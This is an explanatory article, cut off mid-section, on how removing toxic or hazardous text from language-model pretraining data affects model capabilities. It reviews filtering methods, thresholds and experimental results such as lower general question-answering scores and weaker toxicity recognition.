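# The capability cost of removing harmful content from pretraining data

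## What is removed from pretraining data, and how is the cost measured?

Developers filter pretraining data by removing selected documents from the text they use to train a language model. They filter mostly for quality, but some also filter for safety, removing certain abusive, pornographic or dangerous text so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce it. Training without these documents may also weaken other abilities, leaving the model worse at biology or at recognising insults. Researchers study how large this loss is, and which abilities it affects, by comparing models trained with and without the removed text.

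A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is the base model. In post-training, developers turn this into an assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

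The usual yardstick during pretraining is the loss, the model's average surprise at the next token. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^{L}$: a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens.

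Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a public archive of raw web pages. Two older corpora, C4 and the Pile, recur in the experiments. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes C4 as a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, cut down to well-formed English, and the Pile as an 800-gigabyte mixture of 22 sources that include books, research papers, code and legal text. Current corpora are far bigger. The web portion of the corpus in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) started from 245 billion raw pages. That is too many for people to read, so software selects which text to keep. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), developers usually filter for quality, then remove duplicates, then filter out toxic text.

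### How a filter works

A safety filter scores every document and removes those that score above a threshold. (Conditional pretraining, an alternative, keeps the harmful text and labels it.) The crudest way to score documents is with a blocklist. C4 originally excluded every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. This method is fast but ignores context, so it may remove medical advice, which can share much of its vocabulary with pornography.

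A classifier, which is a smaller model trained on labelled examples to give each document a score, does better. For toxicity, meaning rude, insulting, threatening, profane or hateful language, most studies have used the Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a common test of how readily models produce toxic text, reports that Perspective's model was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Perspective's makers calibrated its score, which runs from 0 to 1, to be readable as a probability, and the paper counts anything above 0.5 as toxic.

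The amount of data removed depends heavily on the threshold. Longpre and colleagues ran Perspective over C4 and tried five thresholds. A threshold of 0.95 left 98% of the data, 0.9 left 95%, 0.7 left 86%, 0.5 left 76% and 0.3 left 61%. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, so a developer who follows it could remove anywhere from 5% to 39% of C4.

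A threshold of 0.5 on Perspective's toxicity score flags a quarter of C4, but human readers probably wouldn't consider that much of it toxic. Longpre and colleagues use "toxic" to mean only that a document triggered the classifier. Perspective was trained on short comments, whereas C4 contains whole web pages, and its high-scoring documents were about 2.5 times as long as the average one. In the Pile, the books contained the most profane and sexual language and also ranked high on predicted quality, so a toxicity filter there removes novels as well as abuse.

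A harmless document that the filter removes is a false positive, and a harmful one that it lets through is a false negative. Lowering the threshold for removal reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The rarer harmful documents are, the more harmless ones the filter removes for each harmful one it catches. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million documents are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It removes 950 harmful documents and 19,980 harmless ones.

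| Invented case, 1,000,000 documents | Harmful removed | Harmful missed | Harmless removed | Harmless share of what was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful, low threshold (95% caught, 2% wrongly flagged) | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 95% |
| 1,000 harmful, high threshold (70% caught, 0.2% wrongly flagged) | 700 | 300 | 1,998 | 74% |
| 100,000 harmful, low threshold (95% caught, 2% wrongly flagged) | 95,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 16% |

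The first and last rows use the same filter with the same error rates. Nearly everything it removes is harmless when the target is one document in a thousand, but most removals are correct when the target is one in ten. Raising the threshold for the rare target keeps about 18,000 more harmless documents but lets through six times as many harmful ones.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from pretraining data. They used a large language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on risky biology, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. On a test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets (its precision). Over a third of the test documents were targets.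 Such documents are far rarer on the open web, so the blocklist's precision there must be lower.

So the team added a second stage, a classifier that rescored whatever the blocklist had flagged. The effect is clearest in their annealing mix, a science-heavy selection of text for the last stretch of pretraining, where the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. The 0.0105 threshold is very low because the team preferred removing too much to missing something, and the removals they sampled reflect this. They included a Wikipedia page on a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

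### Toxic text and hazardous knowledge

The rare and common targets in the invented table roughly correspond to two things people mean by "harmful content". The evidence on the two differs enough that pooling it is a mistake.

Text is toxic because of how it says something, so it can be about any subject, and it is spread over forums, fiction, comment threads and song lyrics. Removing it also removes ordinary human writing, and the amount removed can be large, as the C4 figures show. The filtering is meant to reduce toxic generation, the model's tendency to produce such text itself. The abilities most obviously at risk are those that require familiarity with toxic text, above all toxicity identification, which content moderators want from a model.

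Hazardous knowledge consists of facts, such as which change makes a virus spread more easily or how to build a genetic system for a large virus. These facts appear in comparatively few documents, mostly scientific papers, and a polite tone does not make them safer. Researchers test models on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous facts, such as WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that specialists wrote about biology closely related to weapons work. The forget domain is the subject matter on which performance is meant to fall, and the retain domain is everything else. The retain-domain skills most at risk are those closest to the forget domain, in ordinary virology, immunology and medicine.

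The standard test for the retain domain is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics and on which guessing scores 25%. An average over 57 subjects can hide a loss in one or two, so O'Brien and colleagues report one score for the 53 subjects with no close tie to biology and another for high-school and college biology, because collateral damage would appear first in benign biology.

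### The paired comparison and its confounds

To measure the cost, a researcher trains two models that differ only in whether someone filtered the data, gives both the same tests, and subtracts:

$$\text{cost} = \text{score}_{\text{unfiltered}} - \text{score}_{\text{filtered}}.$$

If the unfiltered model scores 45% on MMLU and the filtered one 44%, the cost is one percentage point. Comparing models from different companies would reveal very little about this cost, since they differ in many other ways. Even carefully matched models usually differ in more than the filtering.

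The plainest difference is size. A filtered corpus is smaller, and models learn less from less text. When Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filtering hurt question answering on unrelated subjects, they conceded that the shrinkage of the data might explain it. One can estimate how much shrinkage alone should cost. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for loss, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

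$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

For 6.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.091. Removing a tenth of the tokens raises it to about 2.098, an increase of a third of one percent. The formula doesn't account for which tokens are removed, so this estimate applies to a random tenth. Filters don't select text at random, so a much larger increase would suggest that the content of the removed text was responsible.

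Researchers can also hold the amount of training constant. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the remaining documents for slightly more than one pass, until they had seen the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. This introduces repetition as a confound, but apparently a mild one, since Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which up to four passes over the same data barely worsened the loss. Replacing the removed documents introduces a confound that is harder to dismiss. In one setting, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap in the annealing mix with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text steady. The filtered model therefore lost some papers and gained others. If the added papers are more instructive than the ones they replaced, the comparison will understate how much capability filtering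 removes.

Noise also makes small drops in capability hard to detect. Two training runs on identical data with different random starting points produce slightly different models, and a test with few questions adds sampling error. On an 868-question version of WMDP-Bio, a model that gets about 40% right has a standard error of 1.7 points from the choice of questions alone. In pretraining, Reflection AI's engineers judge a change to the recipe by compute efficiency, which is the computation the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss, divided by the computation the new recipe used. They found that a change had to move this ratio by more than 5% before they could distinguish it from noise. A filter that removes one document in a hundred could easily reduce compute efficiency by less than that, and comparing a single pair of models would not reveal the drop.

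The last confound is that a benchmark measures only what it tests, and it is the confound most likely to mislead because it produces a reassuring result. MMLU contains no questions in African American English or about whether a remark is hateful, so a model could lose the ability to understand the dialect and to recognize hateful remarks without its score falling. A benchmark also can't show a loss in a small model that scores 26% by guessing, so it matters that O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio. They also found that the question format can inflate scores, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the public WMDP-Bio questions right. They therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

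Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which toxic text to remove and to score the toxicity of their models' outputs, so any blind spot in the tool affects both the filtering and the evaluation. Perspective has also changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warns that updates can leave the scores stored in older datasets out of date, and that results from different years may not be comparable. Researchers will soon be unable to rescore those datasets with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to a replacement.

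Commercial developers have the data and computers to settle many of these questions, but they publish very little. The recent technical report for Beam, Reflection AI's open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, is detailed on other subjects but has only one paragraph on safety filtering. For quality filtering, it gives token counts at each stage, from 111 trillion tokens of web text (excluding other languages) down to 9.7 trillion. It also reports that a standard set of quality rules would have discarded 80–88% of the technical web text that Reflection AI wanted to keep. The safety paragraph says that Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexually explicit and similar content, and sensitive personal data, and plans detection "for individual harms" in future. It doesn't report a threshold, the share of documents removed, or a comparison with an unfiltered model.

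A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had also complained that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Most of what outsiders know about the capability lost to filtering therefore comes from much smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters in Longpre and colleagues' study and 6.9 billion in O'Brien and colleagues'.

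## Do models trained without toxic text keep their general performance?

Most of the evidence that toxicity filtering makes a model worse at unrelated tasks comes from one 2023 study. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the data's age, sources, quality or toxicity one at a time. For the toxicity experiment, they scored every document in C4 with Perspective and trained one model at each of the five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also trained one with the filter reversed, removing only the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores (below 0.06).

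Small base models are bad at answering questions without further training, so the team finetuned each one, training it a little longer on examples from Natural Questions, a widely used question-answering dataset. The team then tested the models on 27 question-answering datasets and grouped the results by the kind of material the questions were based on. "Contrast sets" are existing questions altered slightly to make them harder. Each figure below is the percentage change from the model trained on all of C4.

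| Kind of question | Threshold 0.95 (98% of C4 kept) | 0.9 (95%) | 0.7 (86%) | 0.5 (76%) | 0.3 (61%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| Web | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Books | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Biomedical | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Academic | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Common sense | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
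| Contrast sets | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Average | +0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.7 |

The average score fell each time more toxic text was removed, from a 0.2% gain with 98% of the data kept to a 2.7% loss with 61% kept. Removing the least toxic text instead raised the average by 1.7%. A 2.7% loss is small and would lower a score of 50 to a little under 49, but any loss is surprising because the questions have nothing to do with toxicity.

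Performance fell most on questions based on web pages and on Wikipedia. Several question sets belong to both groups, so the two results are not fully independent. Performance on biomedical questions fell 3% when the filter removed 5% of the data, and hardly any further when it removed another third. Performance on academic questions barely changed, which is surprising because three of the four biomedical sets also belong to the academic group. Either the fourth, BioASQ, accounts for most of the biomedical drop, or the remaining academic sets improved enough to offset it.

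Longpre and colleagues could train each model only once, so it is hard to judge how much of this is noise. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea. They removed chat logs, emails, subtitles and similar text from the Pile, about 1% of the corpus, and the model then did 3.7% worse on web questions and 3.5% worse on academic ones. Removing so little data can't plausibly explain all of those drops. The average changed by only 0.4%. The figures for single kinds of question therefore aren't very reliable, and the average change of −0.7% at a threshold of 0.9 could be noise, but the averages of −2.0% and −2.7% probably aren't.

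The descending order of the five averages is also evidence that filtering has an effect. If it had none, the averages would fall in that order once in 120 times. An unusually good run of the unfiltered model couldn't produce the order, because it would shift all five figures by the same amount.

### Is the loss only missing data?

The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, so the loss may simply reflect the smaller corpus, as Longpre and colleagues conceded.

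The filtered models, however, trained for as long as the unfiltered one. The study lists a single training length for its 1.5-billion-parameter models, 88,064 steps of 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 185 billion tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes a newer open corpus, puts C4 at 175 billion tokens. Longpre and colleagues used a slightly different version of C4, but these figures imply about one pass over the data for the unfiltered model and about 1.7 passes for the model trained on 61% of it. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, up to four passes over the same data did little harm, so repetition alone should have barely hurt performance. The filter may have removed more text than the document count implies, because toxic documents tend to be long, but the corpus would have had to shrink below about 46 billion tokens before the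 model reached four passes.

That argument is about average loss, but answering questions depends on particular facts. If only three pages in C4 mention a fact, removing two of them could leave the model unable to answer a question about it while hardly changing its loss. Removing pages at random would do the same kind of damage, so having less data could still explain part of the drop.

Longpre and colleagues' other runs help narrow this down, because they removed similar amounts of text by different criteria. Their quality filter used a classifier, built by Google for two earlier models, that scores a document by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They also trained nine models on the Pile, each without one kind of source.

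| What Longpre and colleagues removed | Corpus | Share kept | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text | C4 | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest-quality text, lenient filter | C4 | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality text, stricter filter | C4 | 73% | +1.2% |
| Most toxic text | C4 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Highest-quality text | C4 | 73% | −3.1% |
| Code and mathematics | Pile | 81% | −0.1% |
| Biomedical papers | Pile | 85% | −1.2% |
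| Books | Pile | 93% | −2.7% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | Pile | 93% | −1.4% |
| Common Crawl pages | Pile | 73% | −4.8% |

Two of the C4 models each trained on 73% of the corpus, but their performance differed by more than four percentage points depending on which text was removed. Removing the lowest-quality text raised performance by 1.2%, and removing the highest-quality text lowered it by 3.1%. A quality filter that discarded more than half of C4 still left the average 0.7% above the unfiltered model's. In the Pile, removing all the code and mathematics, almost a fifth of the corpus, lowered performance by 0.1%, whereas removing the books, about 7%, lowered it by 2.7%.

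Having less data may still have hurt performance. The quality filter's 1.2% gain could be the net result of a loss from shrinking the corpus and a larger gain from removing junk. Removing a random 27% of C4 would leave the mix of good and bad text about the same, so the result should fall somewhere between +1.2% and −3.1%. The halfway point, about −1%, is only a guess, but if it were right, roughly half of the toxicity filter's 2% loss would come from having less data and the other half from losing what the toxic documents contained.

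Longpre and colleagues did not train a control model on data with random documents removed. Such a control would test whether the loss came from removing toxic text in particular or from having less text. The researcher would delete a random 39% of C4, train a model for the same 88,064 steps, finetune it in the same way and compare it with the model from the strictest toxicity filter. If both lost 2.7%, the toxicity of the removed text would be irrelevant, and a developer could avoid the loss by collecting more clean text. If the model trained on the randomly reduced data lost nothing, replacement text would help only if it had whatever the toxic documents had. The researcher would need several random selections to measure how much the score varies by chance.

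The run trained without the least toxic text is the closest test of whether toxicity filtering hurts performance mainly by leaving less data. Removing that text cut 8% of C4, more than the toxicity filter removed at a threshold of 0.9, but the model improved. This is evidence against missing data as the main cause.

### What a toxicity filter removes besides toxicity

In both corpora, the quality classifier rated highly toxic documents above the least toxic ones. The clearest example is the Pile's books, which score high on both toxicity and quality. Removing them lowered performance as much as applying the strictest toxicity filter to C4. Removing Common Crawl or the pages linked from Reddit also lowered performance, and both contain a lot of toxic text. Longpre and colleagues attribute the value of these three sources to their variety. Each covers so many subjects that removing Common Crawl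 lowered performance on academic questions (−5.9%), while removing the academic papers didn't (+2.2%).

C4 is a web crawl without a separate collection of books, so the toxicity filter there must have removed something else of value, possibly fiction, long forum discussions or reporting on crime. The length of toxic documents probably didn't make them useful, since the models trained on only 512 tokens at a time. The gain from removing the least toxic text may have occurred because the lowest toxicity scores go to pages that hardly mention people, such as product listings, from which a model learns little about answering questions.

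The quality filter also made models produce more toxic text than the unfiltered model, by 7% to 11% across all four thresholds. The filter may have left the corpus with a larger share of well-written toxic documents, but that can't be the full explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score is too crude to predict either effect.

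Filtering for toxicity partly undoes the work of filtering for quality. A toxicity filter can remove a novel that the quality filter scored highly, because it has violent or sexual scenes, and easily let through a dull, repetitive page.

### Do the tests themselves contain toxic text?

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, looked for part of the explanation in the benchmarks. They worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models, and filtered 366 gigabytes of web text without a toxicity classifier. Instead they wrote four "trigger phrases", short statements of the rhetoric that they wanted to remove, such as a claim that illegal immigrants take working people's jobs. They appended each phrase to the opening of every document and used an unfiltered model with 1.5 billion parameters to compute how probable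 the phrase was in that position. A document's score was the highest result for any phrase,

$$s(d) = \max_{t}\ \log p(t \mid d),$$

where $d$ is the opening of the document and $t$ is a trigger phrase. A high score means that the phrase follows naturally from the document, which therefore probably expresses similar views. After applying a blocklist, the team removed documents that scored above −4.0. The resulting corpus was 3.7% smaller than the original.

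The method was imprecise, and most of what it removed was ordinary writing, much of it political. Eleven of the team's colleagues read samples of the documents. Of those with high scores, they judged 9.4% harmful and about 83% harmless, while 5.9% discussed or opposed hateful views without promoting them. Of those with low scores, they judged 0.7% harmful. The examples the team printed include the rules of a newspaper's comment section and a complaint about media panic over flu.

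Ngo and colleagues then trained models with 355 million parameters, all for the same number of steps. They tested the models on LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, and measured their perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which consists largely of sentences from the news.

| Training data (355 million parameters) | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity (lower is better) |
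|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.0% | 41.3 |
| Blocklist only | 62.2% | 46.7 |
| Blocklist and trigger phrases | 67.5% | 43.5 |

These figures are hard to reconcile. Ngo and colleagues applied the trigger phrases after the blocklist, so the third model's training data should have lacked everything the second's lacked, and more. Yet the third model scored five points higher on LAMBADA, so losing the text that the blocklist removed can't explain the second model's lower score. It is hard to believe that removing some extra political documents improved the corpus enough to account for the gap. More likely, the two runs differed in some other way, perhaps in the breadth of the blocklist, or the blocklist-only run scored low by chance.

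The first and third models are easier to compare. Their half-point difference on LAMBADA means little, because models filtered with just one of the four phrases scored anywhere from 67.1% to 69.1%. On the news benchmark, every model filtered with trigger phrases did worse than the unfiltered one. The higher perplexity of the model filtered with all four phrases is equivalent to a 0.053 rise in loss. For a model of this size and length of training, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that removing a random 3.7% of the tokens would raise loss by about 0.003. The benchmark may measure perplexity per word rather than per token, but that couldn't explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that the filter targeted political writing and the benchmark consists of news.

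Ngo and colleagues searched the news benchmark with their blocklist and found that 2.3% of its examples contained a listed word. Some of these examples were hateful, including violent remarks about gay people and about criminals. Others only mentioned abortion, suicide or welfare. The team suggested that this partly explains the drop, since a model never trained on such text is worse at predicting it, and that the benchmark therefore gives developers an incentive to leave such text in the training data.

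Their own follow-up suggests that the undesirable text in benchmarks isn't the reason filtered models score lower on them. They trained two smaller models, with 128 million parameters each, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered with a blocklist, and tested both before and after deleting the benchmark examples that contained listed words. The filtered model's perplexity was 10% higher on both the full news benchmark (80.4 against 73.1) and the cleaned one (94.3 against 85.7). The gap on LAMBADA also stayed almost the same, at 2.8 points before and 2.7 after.

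### Why did filtering help in Dolma?

Later papers often repeat the 2023 result. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites it when warning that filters remove high-quality data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites the question-answering losses to argue for keeping toxic text, although its own models' MMLU scores hardly changed with the amount of toxic text.

Soldaini and colleagues found the opposite in the best documented later experiment. They assembled Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, and tested each cleaning step by training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. They trained two small classifiers on labelled online comments, one for hate and one for sexually explicit or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and removed every web sentence that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004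 removed 29.1–34.9%. Models did better with either threshold than without the filter, and generally did best with the stricter one.

The team plotted these results as curves over the course of training. The main one shows performance on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short description. The curves are less exact than Longpre and colleagues' percentages, and the models were again small, but the direction of the effect is clear enough to need explaining.

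Much of the difference may come from how much text each study removed at a time. Longpre and colleagues deleted whole documents, even long articles with a single abusive passage, while Soldaini and colleagues deleted individual sentences and kept the surrounding text. If the value of toxic documents lies mostly in their non-toxic text, deleting sentences preserves most of that value.

The starting data also differed. Rules had already removed malformed text from C4, whereas Dolma's web text came more directly from Common Crawl and contained more spam and pornography. A toxicity filter applied to such text may act partly as a quality filter. Soldaini and colleagues did find that their quality, content and deduplication filters removed very little of the same text, but their quality rules mostly check form, such as whether a paragraph ends in punctuation, and fluent pornographic spam can pass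 such checks.

The strict threshold removes every sentence scoring above 0.0004, which is so close to zero that the filter can't be selecting only for toxicity. It may also remove informal or badly written sentences, in which case the gain would be real but misleading as evidence about toxic text. This objection applies less to the lenient threshold, where filtering also helped.

Finally, the two studies tested different skills, which alone could explain part of their disagreement. Soldaini and colleagues tested models without finetuning on eight tasks covering common sense, science and reading. Longpre and colleagues finetuned their models and used many more factual questions. In their table, performance on common-sense questions fell much less than performance on web and Wikipedia questions, and it even improved at the two most lenient thresholds.

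Soldaini and colleagues chose the lenient threshold for the released corpus, even though the strict one scored better, because the strict one removed too much text. Their filters overlapped so little that using all of them at full strength would have left too little text for a corpus of two to three trillion tokens.

### Filters in more recent models

Developers of recent open models have used toxicity filters in ways that make it hard to tell how the filters affect performance. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers scored web text in nine languages and removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each. They presented the filter as a compliance measure, alongside the removal of personal data and of sites that had opted out of AI crawling, and their description of it includes no comparison with unfiltered text. They also exempted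 code, mathematics and the educational subsets of the web, which they considered clean already. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, removing a similar share of C4 changed the average score by −0.7%, which is too small to distinguish from noise with a single pair of runs. If larger models behave the same way, a filter as mild as the one for Apertus should reduce performance very little, and perhaps even less with so much text exempt.

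Developers often change several filters at once, which hides the effect of each. *FLUX* (2026) compares four versions of a web-cleaning pipeline using models with 530 million parameters. The final version drops the previous version's obscenity blocklist but also adds six rules for cleaning individual lines, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of removing the blocklist.

Text described as "unfiltered" has sometimes been filtered too. *Toxicity of the Commons* notes that FineWeb, a large open web corpus that the Apertus developers also drew on, and the corpus for Meta's Llama 3 exclude whole websites that appear on a list of unwanted addresses. An experiment that adds a toxicity filter to FineWeb therefore measures the performance lost by removing what the address list missed. That loss could be close to zero even if removing all the adult and abusive text had a large effect.

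The small models in these comparisons may also be too weak to reveal a loss. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute as Dolma, tested data choices on models of up to one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. It warns that models trained with little computation can score at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so for these tests it measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can change before the model starts choosing that answer. It also dropped some yes-or-no tests because models kept switching between the two answers. A toxicity filter that keeps a large model from learning some facts could therefore look harmless in a small model that has yet to learn them. Longpre and colleagues partly avoided this problem by finetuning their models, which may be one reason they found a loss.

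More computation could also change the result because a model trained for much longer would run short of new text. Soldaini and colleagues' test models were trained on 150 billion tokens from a web collection of more than two trillion, so they never ran short, however much the filter removed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on a raw pool of web text with models trained on filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens. With enough computation, the models trained on the raw pool overtook those trained on every filtered version. Those filters select for quality, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of removing toxic text. If the same pattern holds for toxicity filters, removing a third of the web may help a model trained on a small part of what remains and hurt one trained on all of it many times over.

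## Why do these models become worse at recognising toxicity?

Removing toxic text from a corpus makes a model trained on it less likely to write such text, but also worse at recognising it. This is a drawback for companies that use language models to moderate comments or screen requests to other models. Longpre and colleagues measured both effects in the models they trained on C4 filtered at different Perspective toxicity thresholds.

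To measure how well the models recognise toxicity, the researchers finetuned each one on labelled examples from three datasets and then tested it on examples it had not seen. Social Bias Frames contains remarks that imply offensive stereotypes. Toxigen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them subtle. DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote in successive rounds to fool a classifier, and the researchers used the test sets from the third and fourth rounds. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 50%.

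To test generation, the team skipped the finetuning and had each model continue every prompt 25 times. They counted the prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation 0.5 or higher. All figures below are percentages.

| Training data (share of C4 kept) | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation |
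|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed (92%) | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 49.6 |
| All of C4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 41.8 |
| Threshold 0.95 (98%) | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 41.9 |
| Threshold 0.9 (95%) | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 40.3 |
| Threshold 0.7 (86%) | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 34.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 (76%) | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
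| Threshold 0.3 (61%) | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 19.8 |

The strictest filter more than halved the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation, but it also raised the share of pairs the model ranked wrongly in DynaHate's fourth round from 16% to 24%. Most of that increase occurred between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3. Averaged over the four tests, toxicity identification fell by 1.8% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 5.2% at 0.3, so a developer who filtered at 0.5 could get a good part of the reduction in toxic output with a fairly small loss in identification.

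The pattern was the same on the Pile, but identification fell less, by 2.7% at the strictest threshold. The model trained on that data still gave toxic continuations to 78.5% of toxic prompts, compared with 55.0% for the equivalent C4 model. The filtered Pile presumably still contained more toxic text than the filtered C4, which may explain the smaller fall. In both corpora, the average score dropped at every stricter threshold, which would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times.

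On every test in the table, the model trained without the *least* toxic text identified toxicity best. Some of its lead may be luck. The study lists scores for the unfiltered C4 model twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters, and on Social Bias Frames they are 91.2 and 93.1. This difference of almost two points arose without any filtering, whether Longpre and colleagues pretrained two models or finetuned one model twice. Measured against the higher score, the gain on Social Bias Frames is only 0.1 points. The gains on DynaHate are still 1.0 and 1.5 points, and the drops of seven and nine points under the strictest filter are far too big to be noise of this kind.

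The team advised developers who want a model for moderation to remove the least toxic text and leave it to later stages of training to curb toxic output. Strict quality filtering may have the same benefit. The strictest of their quality filters, which kept only 46% of C4, produced a model that scored 93.3, 91.4, 89.9 and 86.6 on the four tests, about as well as the model trained without the least toxic text.

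### Why finetuning didn't repair the deficit

Longpre and colleagues measured these scores after finetuning every model on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, and the filtered models still did worse. A developer therefore can't assume that brief finetuning on moderation data will make up for what the filter removed.

The finetuning ran for 10,000 steps of 128 examples, each at most 128 tokens long, so a model processed at most 164 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what it had processed in pretraining. That is probably enough to teach a model which of its existing distinctions to use, but too little to teach it much that is new, such as the meaning of coded insults it has rarely seen.

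Toxigen is a partial exception, since even the strictest filter lowered its score by only 0.9 points. Its statements are machine-written and may follow patterns that a model can learn quickly during finetuning. Perspective also probably misses much of the subtle prejudice that Toxigen tests for, so the filter probably left similar text in the corpus.

The smaller size of the filtered corpus complicated the results on general performance, but it is a poor explanation for the decline in recognising toxicity. The Pile experiments include two models that each trained on about 81% of the full corpus, one without toxic text and one without code and mathematics.

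| What Longpre and colleagues removed from the Pile | Share kept | Change in identification | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text (threshold 0.5) | 81% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| Code and mathematics | 81% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| Books | 93% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 93% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl pages | 73% | −1.9% | −2.1% |

Removing code and mathematics left toxicity identification unchanged or slightly better. Removing the books, about 7% of the corpus, hurt identification almost as much as a toxicity filter that discarded 19% of the corpus, but reduced toxic output far less. The books contain profanity and sex, but they also show people insulting and threatening one another in context, and how others react. A model may need that context to tell an insult from a joke, though the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the books'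 other qualities.

### Toxicity as a direction inside the model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard proposed an explanation based on how a model stores concepts. A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research suggests that many concepts, or features, correspond to directions in this space. The further an arrow extends in the direction for toxicity, the more strongly the model represents the text as toxic.

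A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and some overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Li and colleagues measure a feature's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is an arrow of length one in the direction of feature $i$. For arrows of length one, the product $v_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The absolute value is there because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones, since a change in one feature forces a change in the other.

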